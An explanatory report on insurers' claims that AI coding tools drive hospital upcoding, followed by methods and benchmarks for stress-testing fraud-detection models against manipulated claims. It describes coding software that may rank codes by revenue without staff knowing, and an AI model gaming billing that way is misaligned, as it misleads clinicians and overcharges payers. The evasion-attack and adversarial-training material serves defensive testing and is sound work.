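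The September figure of $942 million covers only the association's member companies. It can't be added to the March estimates, which are national and cover overlapping periods. The member companies insure more than 100 million people, so the extra cost is less than $5 per person per year.

The association's detailed example this time is major bowel surgery. Niasse reports that diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose 55 percent between early 2023 and the end of 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose 33 percent. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 55 percent rise could be from 2 to about 3 patients in a hundred or from 20 to 31. Anaemia diagnoses also increased, again without an increase in transfusions.

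The association suggests that AI is well suited to finding such conditions because a single laboratory value may be enough to identify them. This is plausible, since a program can check every test result for every patient, which a busy coder can't do. But a diagnosis that software finds this way may well be true. Bot Mutiny quotes remarks to CNBC by Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University, who thinks many of the added diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals used to miss. He thinks others raise the payment without affecting the patient's care. In those cases, an accurate code can still place the patient in a payment group meant for people who need more care.

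The insurers' representatives were more cautious than the headlines. Luke Chalker, a BCBSA vice president, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that the findings suggest AI is one of them. Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, reports that Chalker's colleague Razia Hashmi conceded to reporters that there may be "an element of correct coding", though she thought technology-enabled upcoding more likely. The September release is evidence of higher coding intensity, but it included no chart review to separate fuller recording from unsupported codes. Bot Mutiny notes that the release doesn't show that any particular diagnosis was improper.

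### The hospitals' explanations

The American Hospital Association (AHA) told CNBC that the September analysis lacked necessary context. It had made its main arguments a month earlier, when it responded to similar accusations in *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026). The paper attributes rising complexity to an ageing population, more chronic disease, changes in coding guidelines and the movement of simpler care out of hospital wards. It also says that AI helps hospitals code more accurately and that people still check the codes.

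Moving simpler cases to outpatient care can substantially raise the share of a hospital's admissions that are complex. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients, 50 of them complex, and then starts treating eight of the simple cases as outpatients. Complex cases now make up 50 of 92 admissions, or 54.3 percent, although the hospital codes every patient as before. Wennberg and colleagues found an increase of about this size at the slower-growing 90 percent of hospitals. Insurers could test this explanation by following each type of patient across both inpatient and outpatient claims.

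Ageing is a weaker explanation for these data. It matters more in Medicare than among privately insured patients, and it can hardly explain why diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth tripled in three years. National trends also don't explain why some hospitals changed so much faster than others. Hashmi made the same point when she asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge.

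The AHA cites a 5 percent rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as a sign of sicker patients. The index is the average payment weight of a hospital's stays, and the weights depend on the codes. Upcoding would raise the index just as real illness would, so the rise doesn't show which of the two occurred. Measurements that don't depend on billing, such as laboratory results on admission, would be more convincing.

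Companies that sell the tools argue that their products correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The UCLA study by Gabel and colleagues gives this some support, since it found signs of uncoded conditions in about a third of stays, though not all of them were confirmed. Vendors also advertise extra revenue. Wennberg and colleagues cite one that promises an additional $13,000 a year per clinician and another that offers a fivefold return from the first day. These claims show that vendors expect hospitals to value the revenue, but a hospital could earn it with accurate codes.

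### Neither study isolates the effect of AI

Wennberg and colleagues use timing, surveys and press releases to connect the rise in complexity to AI. In one survey they cite, nearly a third of American hospitals reported using generative AI in 2024. Another survey had 43 non-profit hospital respondents, of whom 60 percent were testing or using software that listens to consultations and drafts notes, and 45 percent were testing or using autonomous coding. BCBSA's web article describes a review of hospitals publicly known to use AI, but the published results group hospitals by how fast their coding grew, not by whether they used AI. Digital Health Insights accordingly calls the connection suggestive but not definitive.

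The September analysis has the same gap. The association observes that complex coding grew while more than 60 percent of hospital systems began using AI coding tools, but a national adoption rate can't show whether the hospitals that adopted the tools were the ones whose claims changed.

According to HFMA, Trilliant Health, a company that advises insurers, providers and drug makers, examined doctors' visits from 2018 to 2024 at six large health systems that had publicly announced adopting AI note-taking tools. All six shifted towards higher-paying visit codes, to different degrees. However, this shift means little without a comparison with similar systems that did not adopt the tools, especially since the guidelines for coding visits changed during those years.

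A better comparison would use the differences in when hospitals switch the tools on. The table uses invented figures for the share of complex stays.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that start using the tool this year | 50% | 57% | 7 points |
| Similar hospitals that start next year | 50% | 54% | 4 points |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

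effect = (57 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 3 points

The later adopters show roughly what would have happened to the early adopters without the tool. This comparison works only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand and the early adopters did not hire coding consultants or revise their documentation at the same time. A health system could avoid much of this uncertainty by randomly choosing which departments get the tool first.

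An effect of 3 points would still not show whether the new codes were accurate. To determine that, reviewers would need to check charts from both groups without knowing which hospitals used AI. Counting diagnoses that don't affect payment would also help, because a tool that simply makes records more complete should increase these too, while one that selects codes for revenue should mostly increase the diagnoses that pay. The research models that Chen and colleagues tested had little bias toward expensive codes, but commercial products that hospitals buy to raise revenue may behave differently.

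### Coding rose before generative AI

Hospitals were reporting increasingly severe conditions long before they had AI coding tools. Wennberg and colleagues cite a *JAMA Network Open* study covering 2012 to 2016, which linked growth in the use of payment groups for major complications to higher payments, without a corresponding increase in how ill patients were. They also cite the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG), which found a sustained shift towards more severe and expensive Medicare stays between 2014 and 2019. Human coders did most of this work. These findings support insurers' general suspicion of rising complexity, but they weaken the case against AI in particular, because any estimate of its effect has to subtract the existing trend.

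Insurers face similar accusations over Medicare Advantage, where they gain from additional diagnoses. The AHA cites MedPAC's 2025 estimate that coding accounted for $40 billion in overpayments to private plans. MedPAC's 2026 projection of $76 billion is not directly comparable because it also includes the effect of enrolling healthier members. The AHA attributes the $40 billion to upcoding, although MedPAC attributes the plans' higher coding intensity partly to fuller documentation. Hospitals object when insurers infer misconduct from coding intensity, but the AHA makes the same inference here.

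Federal audits give stronger evidence of unsupported diagnoses because auditors read the medical records. In an audit of Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama, HHS OIG examined 271 enrollee-years, each covering one member for one year. In 247 of them, the records did not support the diagnosis the insurer had submitted. The errors in the sample led to $769,195 in overpayments, and the auditors estimated that overpayments totaled at least $7 million for 2018 and 2019. Another audit in the series, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*, estimated overpayments of $7.8 million to BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee for 2016 and 2017 and recommended that the insurer refund them.

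The auditors chose codes with a high risk of error, so the 91 percent failure rate in Alabama does not apply to diagnoses in general. A missing record also doesn't establish intent. A plan might submit an unsupported diagnosis because a doctor's office coded an old illness as a current one, or because someone at the plan wanted a higher risk score, and the auditors would count both equally.

Proving deliberate upcoding usually takes a legal investigation, and many cases end before a court decides. In March 2026 the insurer Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to resolve allegations under the False Claims Act, the federal law against submitting false claims to the government. A fact sheet from the American Hospital Association (AHA) describes the case as a settled lawsuit over upcoding, but a settlement is not a court finding that the allegations were true. In May 2026 Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare,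 accusing it of defrauding the state's Medicaid programme of $100 million. In August the AHA listed that lawsuit as filed, with no judgment, so the allegations were still unproven. Neither entry mentions software that searched for profitable codes.

### Why claims rarely reveal an automated search

Nothing in the BCBSA studies, the federal audits or the AHA's account of the two lawsuits shows a program trying combinations of codes. Claims are a poor way to detect such a program, because the payer receives only the version the provider chose to submit.

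Claims could still contain indirect signs of a search for revenue. In a tiered formula, an optimiser gains by adding D30, the invented ordinary complication, only when no other code has already secured the higher payment. Suppose a hospital reports D30 on 12 percent of stays without another complication and on 4 percent of stays with one. The opposite pattern would be more natural, since complications tend to occur together in sicker patients. But a manager who tells staff to look for one missing complication on every low-paying claim would produce the hospital's pattern without any software. An investigator could treat the pattern as a reason to review patient charts, but not as proof of automation.

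HFMA reports that the Trilliant researchers consider fraud an unlikely explanation for their findings because it would require a conspiracy between vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. This argument is weaker against optimisation than against deliberate fraud, because if several health systems buy the same product, one default setting can move all their codes in the same direction without any coordination. The doctors who approve the product's suggested codes may not know that it ranks them by revenue.

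An investigator would need the software's own records to establish that it searched for higher-paying codes. The most useful records would be the codes it considered, any payment it calculated for each, the suggestions it showed to staff and the ones they rejected. The vendor's training goal also matters, because a model rewarded for revenue can learn to favour expensive codes without calculating payments when it suggests them. Courts and regulators can sometimes demand this material, but an insurer can't reconstruct it from claims alone.

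AI note-taking may make some audits easier. The Trilliant researchers argue that detailed notes give payers evidence to check whether a claim is accurate. This works as long as the notes are an independent account of the visit. Vanessa Moldovan, who works for a company that sells automation software to healthcare providers, told CNBC she worries about people trusting AI-generated diagnoses too much, because those diagnoses can become part of the patient's medical record. If one program drafts the note and another derives the code from it, a false diagnosis in the note will appear to support the claim. An auditor would then have to compare the note with a recording of the visit, laboratory results or the patient's account.

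## Testing a model's resistance to manipulated records

A payer can rarely detect an automated search for profitable codes in past claims, so it has to run one itself to test how well its claims model would resist it. The search is easier for the payer than for a real attacker because the payer can query the model as often as it likes, see the exact scores and apply confidential rules that providers don't know.

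### Running the test

The tester should settle the threat model before running any attack, because once an attack succeeds, someone will be tempted to exclude the field it used.

The tester then selects fraudulent claims that were not in the training data and that the model currently flags, since a fraud the model already misses does not need to be altered to get through. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of neural networks for tabular data, chooses its records in a similar way.

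Testers should change the original claim rather than the numbers that the model receives. Simonetto and colleagues note that lenders calculate some features internally, where applicants can't see them. A payer might calculate a hospital's average number of codes per stay in the same way. If the tester adds a code to the claim and then runs the payer's usual processing, that average changes as it would in practice.

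The tester should use several attacks, including at least one that needs only the model's outputs, and extend each search until the results stop changing. A separate program, ideally the payer's own claims-editing software, then checks every altered claim, because a bug in the attack's repair code could also affect the attack's own check. A medical coder compares the altered claims that succeed with the patients' charts, since some changes may be legitimate corrections.

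Two controls make the results easier to interpret. Testers can run the same claims unaltered, as Djilani and colleagues do, to see how the model normally performs. They can also run the claims with random permitted changes to see how much of the damage requires a deliberate search. The report should state how much detection fell and how many altered claims were both valid and successful.

### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

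Suppose a payer receives 100,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. A model that approves every claim is right 99.8 percent of the time and catches no fraud. *ML-Driven Approaches to Combat Medicare Fraud* (2025) lists the imbalance between legitimate and fraudulent claims among the most significant challenges in detecting Medicare fraud.

Two other measures are more informative:

precision = frauds flagged / all claims flagged

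recall = frauds flagged / all frauds

| | Claims flagged | Frauds among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 99.8% |
| Detector, no attack | 500 | 150 | 30% | 75% | 99.6% |
| Detector, under attack | 380 | 30 | 8% | 15% | 99.5% |

The detector is less accurate than the model that approves everything, because its 350 false alarms outnumber the 150 frauds it catches. The attack lets 120 more frauds through but lowers accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

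Many studies report the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of honest claims that the model wrongly flags. The detector wrongly flags only 350 of the 99,800 honest claims, or 0.35 percent, so it looks excellent on this measure, even though 70 percent of the claims it sends to auditors are honest. *Multiple Inputs Neural Networks for Medicare fraud Detection* (2022) therefore relies on the precision–recall curve and gives the ROC figure only as an indication.

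To draw a precision–recall curve, the tester sorts the claims from most to least suspicious and calculates both measures at each point down the list. The area under the curve (PR-AUC) summarises the whole ranking. Testers often calculate it by averaging the precision at each fraud. If ten claims include two frauds, ranked first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first fraud and 2/4 at the second, so PR-AUC is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. If manipulation pushes the frauds to fifth and tenth place, PR-AUC falls to (1/5 + 2/10) / 2 = 0.2.

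A random ranking has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of fraudulent records in the data. A PR-AUC of 0.1 is therefore poor when a fifth of records are fraudulent but far better than chance when one in 500 is, so scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

A payer with a fixed number of auditors may also want to know how much fraud appears among the claims the model ranks as most suspicious. *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020) describes top decile lift, which divides the fraud rate among the most suspicious tenth of claims by the overall rate. If 200 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent and the top 10,000 contain 160 of them, the lift is 1.6% / 0.2% = 8. If an attack leaves only 40 in the top 10,000, the lift falls to 2, and auditing those claims finds a quarter as many frauds.

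### FraudBench: one model, several answers

FraudBench, a 2026 benchmark from Zeng and colleagues, measures how much a test's result depends on how the tester handles validity. It covers four public datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Content | Rules that the test checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 284,807 | 0.17% | Card payments | None, because most fields are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% | Online payments | Valid categories, no negative amounts or counts |
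| Lending Club | 1,340,968 | 20% | Loans | Instalment formula, limits on account numbers, valid categories |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Simulated card payments | Valid categories and ranges |

The benchmark includes a small neural network, the boosted-tree model XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from these two and a logistic regression. The researchers repeated the experiments with three random seeds and averaged the results, so some of the counts below are fractions.

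They compared three attack protocols. The first ignores the rules. The second runs the same attack, then discards the invalid records. The third repairs the record after every step so that it follows the rules. On Lending Club the repair recalculates the instalment, and on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov it restores a single category in each categorical field.

A stricter version of the third protocol adds a mutability mask, a list with a one for each field the attacker can change and a zero for the rest. Multiplying each step by the mask leaves the fields the attacker can't change untouched.

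The table shows the results of the gradient attack CAPGD on the neural network. A feasible change is a changed prediction on a record that obeyed every rule in the test.

| | IEEE-CIS | Lending Club | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible changes, filtering afterwards | 0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Feasible changes, repair during attack | 93.7 | 2,071.0 | 17.0 |
| Feasible changes, repair and mask | 4.3 | 2,832.3 | 13.0 |
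| PR-AUC, no attack | 0.433 | 0.308 | 0.626 |
| PR-AUC, unconstrained attack | 0.075 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| PR-AUC, repair during attack | 0.079 | 0.105 | 0.440 |
| PR-AUC, repair and mask | 0.412 | 0.105 | 0.501 |

On the Lending Club data, the unconstrained attack changed thousands of predictions, but almost every altered loan broke a rule, such as the one that the instalment must match the amount, rate and term. A tester who discarded these records would have found 3.7 successes and might have declared the model safe. Recalculating the instalment at each step revealed thousands of valid attacks.

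Adding the mask, which takes fields away from the attacker, raised the number of changed predictions on valid records from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, but the total number of changed predictions stayed almost the same. With repair alone, 73.2 percent of the changed predictions were on valid records, which implies about 2,829 changes in total. With the mask, all 2,832 were on valid records, so the attack could change about as many predictions using only the borrower's own fields. The difference in validity probably arises because the repair corrects only the instalment, while the mask also freezes fields such as the number of open accounts, which the attack had been pushing past their limits.

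When a fifth of loans are bad, the lowest possible PR-AUC is about 0.11, which results from ranking every bad loan below every good one. The attacked model scored 0.105, so its ranking was almost completely backwards.

On IEEE-CIS, the unconstrained attack left fractions in the categorical fields, so none of its records was valid. Repair raised the number of feasible changes to 93.7, and the mask then cut it to 4.3 and restored most of the lost PR-AUC. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model's most useful information was in fields the attacker couldn't reach, such as the platform's internal risk features. The result is reassuring only if the mask is right. If fraudsters can influence even one important field that the tester has locked, the true number could be closer to 93.7.

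Medical claims could resemble either dataset. A claims model that relies mostly on diagnosis codes is closer to the loan model, because the provider chooses the codes. A claims model that relies on the payer's own records of past care is closer to the IEEE-CIS model.

On Sparkov, an unconstrained test would suggest the opposite mistake, that the detector was useless, because its PR-AUC fell to 0.005, about what a random ranking would score. When the attack had to follow rules and leave locked fields unchanged, the PR-AUC was 0.501. This was still a fifth lower than without an attack, although only 13 predictions changed. Some frauds moved down the ranking without crossing the threshold, which matters to a payer that audits from the top of the list. The count of feasible changes misses these frauds, but PR-AUC alone doesn't show whether the attacks were valid.

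### What FraudBench leaves out

FraudBench barely tests replacing one category with another, the change that matters most in billing. The main experiments let each field move by at most 0.1, so in a one-hot encoding the current category can fall only to 0.9 and any other can rise only to 0.1. The repair step keeps the largest entry, which is always the original category. Judging by the published settings, the repaired attacks work almost entirely by changing amounts and counts.

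If Zeng and colleagues attacked every test loan, their 2,832 feasible changes amount to a success rate of about 11 percent. They kept a tenth of each dataset and used a fifth of that for testing, which leaves about 26,800 loans. The count covers any changed prediction, so it may include good loans that the attack caused the model to reject. A payer's report should give the number of fraudulent claims attacked, the number that escaped detection, and, separately, the number of honest claims that the model began to flag.

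Some of the test sets contain very few frauds. By the same calculation, CCFD's has about ten, so each one accounts for about ten percentage points of recall. The neural network's PR-AUC on CCFD under attack was 0.598, with a standard deviation of 0.262 across three seeds, too few for a reliable estimate when results vary this much. Even if an attack fails on all 30 frauds in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

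The researchers acknowledge several other limits. The budget measures statistical distance instead of money, and they have not yet added evolutionary attacks such as MOEVA. They also report results under the third protocol, in which the attack obeys the rules as it runs, only for the neural network and the ensemble. For XGBoost by itself, they report results only for unconstrained attacks and for filtering afterwards.

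The test protocol can change which model looks best. When the researchers ran Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's outputs, on IEEE-CIS, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC (0.109) and XGBoost the lowest (0.037). After filtering, XGBoost had the highest (0.548) and the neural network the lowest (0.432). Neither ranking shows which model would do better against an attacker who keeps every record valid.

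### TabularBench: more networks and a stronger attack

TabularBench covers more kinds of neural network and uses a stronger attack, CAA, which combines CAPGD with MOEVA. Simonetto and colleagues evaluated more than 200 versions of five network designs on data about loans, phishing addresses, botnet traffic, malware and the survival of intensive-care patients. Their main measure is recall on the records an attacker would want to disguise. An attack that produces an invalid record counts as a failure.

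The table gives the lowest and highest recall among the five designs, each with ordinary training.

| Data | Recall before attack | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 95.1–97.8% | 0–95.3% |
| Loans | 66.4–69.5% | 0–53.6% |
| Malicious software | 93.0–99.0% | 93.0–97.0% |
| Phishing | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Intensive care | 72.3–79.8% | 5.3–60.9% |

Under attack, the best and worst loan models differ by more than 50 points, but a buyer who compared only the first column would have little reason to prefer one design to another.

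The high scores may overstate how robust the models are. Simonetto and colleagues describe all the models for detecting malicious software as completely robust, but those records have 24,222 features, and a longer search might still defeat the models, as it did the RLN network on botnet traffic.

The detailed results also contain some useful examples of misleading scores:

- One botnet model had an accuracy of 99.3 percent and an area under the ROC curve of 0.986, yet it caught no botnets at all. It ranked the records well, but its threshold was in the wrong place.
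- One loan model flagged every loan. Its recall was 100 percent before and after the attack, which makes it perfectly robust on the main measure, but only 20 percent of its decisions were correct.
- Another loan model, RLN, kept its full recall of 68.3 percent against an attack that ignored the rules. Against one that obeyed them, its recall was zero.

Some models had collapsed like the first two, so the researchers left them out of their main comparisons. A payer can guard against the same errors by reporting precision and recall at the threshold it uses, alongside PR-AUC.

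In early 2026, the documentation for TabularBench listed three attacks, the same five datasets and the same five model designs. All five designs are neural networks, so the benchmark doesn't directly measure the resistance of the tree models that many payers and lenders use. Djilani and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing tree models and tabular foundation models on three of the datasets.

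### Tree models and the danger of a weak attack

Gradient attacks fail on tree models because the models' scores stay constant between jumps. Some black-box attacks have the same weakness. ZOO, for example, estimates the gradient by changing each field slightly and measuring how the score changes, but a tree model's score usually stays the same.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows that testing a model against only one attack can be misleading. The study scores models on a robustness index, where a lower score means the attack did more damage. On phishing data, XGBoost scored 0.981 against ZOO, almost the same as its ordinary accuracy. Giving ZOO four times as many queries didn't help it, nor did ten times as many rounds of refinement. Square Attack brought the same model down to 0.362. A tester who had used only ZOO and kept increasing its budget would have become more confident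 in a fragile model.

Replacing ZOO with one better attack isn't enough, because the strongest attack varies. On the phishing data, Square Attack did much more damage than HopSkipJump, which left the index at 0.653. On FraudBench's CCFD payments, HopSkipJump did more damage, leaving XGBoost with a PR-AUC of only 0.002, compared with 0.774 under Square Attack. *Boundary on the Table* reports a newer decision-only attack that succeeded about 96 percent of the time against XGBoost, CatBoost (another boosted-tree model) and random forests.

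A model's robustness score also depends on how the tester combines the results of different attacks. Silva and colleagues attacked a CatBoost intrusion detector that classified 99.7 percent of ordinary records correctly. One attack, ZOO, changed none of its predictions, while another, A2PM, changed 89 percent. Their tool, AURORA, calculates a score from 0 to 100 by averaging three percentages and subtracting the result from 100: how often targeted attacks succeed, how often any prediction changes, and how much accuracy falls. The detector's score was 65, which AURORA labels "robust", when averaged over all the attacks suited to tables. It was 13, or "not robust", when only the most effective attacks counted.

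The average score is a poor guide to security because every failed attack raises it. If one attack succeeds 90 percent of the time and nine others never do, the average success rate is 9 percent, but an attacker who uses the first will still succeed 90 percent of the time. The choice of attacks can also make the worst-case score misleading. The same detector scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case against the original versions of the image attacks, which produced invalid records that AURORA gives little weight.

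### What a test on medical claims would add

Most of these results come from finance and network security. FraudBench contains no diagnosis codes, and TabularBench's intensive-care data describe patients' measurements and survival, not bills. Pang and Li (2025) report in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* that insurance fraud detectors are easy to fool, but the paper's data include vehicle claims and appear to concern car insurance.

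A test on medical claims would have to allow whole codes to change, and there are far more codes than these benchmarks have features. Djilani and colleagues left out two of TabularBench's datasets partly because the foundation models accept at most 500 features. A table with one column for each of 70,000 diagnosis codes would have 140 times that many.

The tester could also measure the harm in money by running every altered claim that gets past the model through the payment formula. Suppose 50 altered claims get past one model and bring in an extra $2,000 each, while 20 get past another and bring in an extra $9,000 each. The second model looks better if the tester only counts claims, but it costs the payer $180,000 in overpayments, compared with $100,000 for the first.

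Reliable labels are harder to get in billing than in lending, where the lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. A payer knows only about the fraud it has caught, so a model's recall on past cases is weak evidence of how well it detects schemes that nobody noticed. A tester can instead start with claims whose charts support every code, then add codes that the charts don't support. The tester then knows which claims are false, but the test covers only the kinds of fraud the tester thought of.

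Zeng and colleagues split their records into training and test data at random, without regard to date. Billing rules and codes change every year, and claims from one hospital reflect its habits, so a random split would let the model train on the same hospitals and months it is tested on. Testing it on a later year and on hospitals left out of training would come closer to real use.

The test data should also include honest claims for patients with unusual combinations of conditions. Otherwise a model could pass by flagging every claim for a complicated patient, and the hospitals that treat the sickest people would get most of the false alarms.

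## Building models that resist changed codes

An attacker can't fool a claims model through a field that the model ignores, so the most drastic defence is to blank every feature an attacker could change. Kireev and colleagues use a model with those features blanked as a baseline. It is immune to every attack in the threat model, so a less drastic defence is only worth using if it is more accurate.

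| Data | Ordinary model | Mutable fields blanked | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Online payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

On the Twitter data, blanking barely reduced the model's performance, so no other defence could have done much better. On the loan data, where applicants can influence 28 of the 33 fields, blanking removed about 70 percent of the model's advantage over guessing. A claims model probably resembles the loan model, because the provider chooses most of the codes.

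### Adversarial training as a loop

Adversarial training keeps the mutable fields but trains the model on attacked records with their correct labels. For a claims model, the loop would run as follows:

1. Take a batch of past claims with known labels.
2. For each fraudulent claim, search the valid claims within the attack budget for the one that the current model finds least suspicious.
3. Label that altered claim as fraud, and adjust the model's weights to reduce its loss on both the original and the altered claims.
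4. Move to the next batch and search again, because the weights have changed.

With θ for the weights and the other symbols as in the threat model, the loop tries to solve

min over θ of [ max over x′ of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ], where x′ satisfies T and c(x, x′) ≤ B

Suppose a claim falsely lists D40, and the model has learned that honest claims with D40 usually list D30 too. The search adds D30, and the model's fraud score falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Training on the altered claim teaches the model to give D30 less weight. This usually lowers accuracy, because D30 did help the model recognise honest claims. The search must not delete D40, because the altered claim would then be true, and training on it would teach the model to reject honest claims.

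Step 2 takes most of the computing time. Kireev and colleagues' search runs the model thousands of times and can take seconds per record. At two seconds per record, searching 10,000 fraudulent claims takes about five and a half hours, and repeating the search for 50 passes through the data takes more than 11 days.

To save time, Kireev and colleagues let the training attack use fractional categories, which a gradient attack can search quickly. If the cheapest change to a field costs $2, moving halfway between categories costs $1. This larger set of records contains every real attack within the budget, so a model that resisted the whole set would resist the real attacks too. But the set also contains impossible records, and every change to a field costs only as much as the cheapest one. The model may therefore lose accuracy by learning to resist attacks that nobody could afford. When the researchers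 trained a model of online payments against a $30 budget, it lost so much accuracy that blanking the fields was the better choice.

*DeepTrust* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious Android apps, describes a faster version of adversarial training for yes-or-no features. It starts each search with the changes from the previous training step instead of starting from scratch.

Decision trees need a different source of attacked records because they have no useful gradient. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* uses Square Attack to enlarge the training set by a quarter with altered copies of records, then retrains the trees on the enlarged set. In one test, this lowered accuracy on ordinary records by only 0.001. But a random forest that already resisted the attack fairly well became weaker against medium-sized changes, so the paper recommends a smaller training budget for such models. *Transferable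 Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) had earlier trained a neural network adversarially and passed its embeddings of the categories to tree models, which made the trees more robust in almost every setup.

### Training against the wrong attacker

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist the attacks in step 2 but doesn't guarantee that it will resist others. If a model is trained against an attacker who spends $10, one who spends $1,000 still makes a large profit. Kireev and colleagues also found that after they trained loan models against attackers with a fixed budget of $4,000, attackers who adjusted their spending to the size of the loan could earn more from some of the models than before.

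Training with a budget that rises with each record's value worked better. It protected against both kinds of attacker, and Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the defender doesn't know which to expect. On the loan data, even a lenient version, designed to stop only attacks worth at least $1 million, cut the attacks' success rate by 40 percent without reducing accuracy.

In *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025), the winning team had no samples of the attacked test data, so it approximated the organisers' attack program from the available description and trained on large amounts of its output. The team considered it essential that the training data closely match the test attacks, but a payer has no such description of what providers will try.

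A model's score under attack can improve without the model becoming more resistant to attacks. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) reports that adversarial training raised a credit model's area under the ROC curve during an attack from 0.658 to 0.666. But the score without an attack also rose, from 0.735 to 0.743. The attack lowered the score by 0.077 both before and after training, so the model had improved in general but was no harder to attack.

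### FraudBench's comparison of defences

Zeng and colleagues tested three defences in FraudBench: adding CAPGD attacks to the neural network's training data, clipping any number more than three standard deviations from its field's average, and replacing the network with the ensemble. The attacker had to follow the rules and leave locked fields alone, except on CCFD, which has no rules. All figures are PR-AUC.

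| Data | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping | Attack, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

On Lending Club, adversarial training tripled the score. There and on IEEE-CIS, the trained model under attack did slightly better than the untrained model without an attack. The training may have improved the model's ranking in general, as in Baviskar's test, but the comparison doesn't include the trained model's scores on ordinary records. The conditions also favoured this defence, because the training and the test used the same attack and budget. As in FraudBench's main tests, the attacks altered amounts and counts, not codes.

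Clipping did not help on Lending Club and hurt on the other datasets. The attack moved each number by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, which rarely brings an ordinary value near the clipping limit. Clipping also erases real extremes, such as an unusually large payment that may be a sign of fraud.

The ensemble did worst on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. Its 0.030 on IEEE-CIS is below the roughly 0.035 a random ranking would score. It led on CCFD, but each test there had only about ten frauds. Averaging several models doesn't help much if an attack can change one model's output enough. If three models give fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, but pushing the first to zero lowers the average to 0.4. Zeng and colleagues treat the ensemble as a different model rather than a defence of the neural network, so the figures don't isolate the effect of averaging.

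Most defences for tables come from image research. Dyrmishi and colleagues found only one designed specifically for tables. It adds yes-or-no features that are 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds, for example when a claim lists D20 or D30 but not both. Adding D30 to a claim with D20 then changes two of the model's inputs. This makes it harder for an attacker to find a change that fools the model, but the attacker can still submit any claim they could before.

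### Proving that a few edits are not enough

A robustness certificate covers every permitted change within the budget, including those never tried in a search. It is easiest to calculate for an additive model, in which each field contributes separately to the score.

Suppose a claim scores 2.0 above the threshold for fraud. For each of the four mutable fields, the tester calculates the largest drop in score that any permitted edit could cause. The drops are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3.

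| Edits | Largest total drop | Score above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

No other three edits can lower the score by more than the three largest drops, so any three edits leave the decision unchanged. Four can reverse it. In general, with the drops sorted from largest to smallest and a margin of m, a claim is safe against k edits if

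d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ < m

If a validity constraint forbids two of the edits from appearing together, the claim may withstand all four, so the certificate can understate the claim's safety but never overstate it.

The calculation only requires sorting a list, which is quick even with 70,000 codes. However, an additive model can't learn effects that depend on two codes appearing together. The tester can allow for a few such pairs by adding each pair's worst effect to the drops, but this weakens the certificate.

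How a model spreads its weight also matters. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, describe two older measures. Hardness of evasion is the average number of features that an attacker must change. Weight evenness measures how evenly a linear model spreads its weights over d features:

E = 2/(d − 1) × [ d − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d) ]

where sₖ is the share of the total weight in the k largest weights. E is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when a single feature has all the weight. The four drops above, treated as weights, give 0.70. If one code accounted for 2.1 of the total of 2.2 and the others shared the rest equally, E would be 0.06 and one edit would be enough. A payer that trims its model to the few most predictive codes may cause this problem. Zhang and colleagues note that a spam filter with a smaller vocabulary can be just as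 accurate on ordinary messages but much easier to evade.

### AdvCat: measuring weakness by attack

Many models are too complicated for such a simple proof. *AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that tests these models by attacking them. The model's owner replaces the categories in its test records with meaningless numbers, then gives the service those records and access to the model's labels and confidence scores. The service searches for changes that flip decisions and reports how far accuracy fell and how many queries the attack took. Because the numbers don't show what the categories mean, the owner has to supply any rules about which changes are possible.

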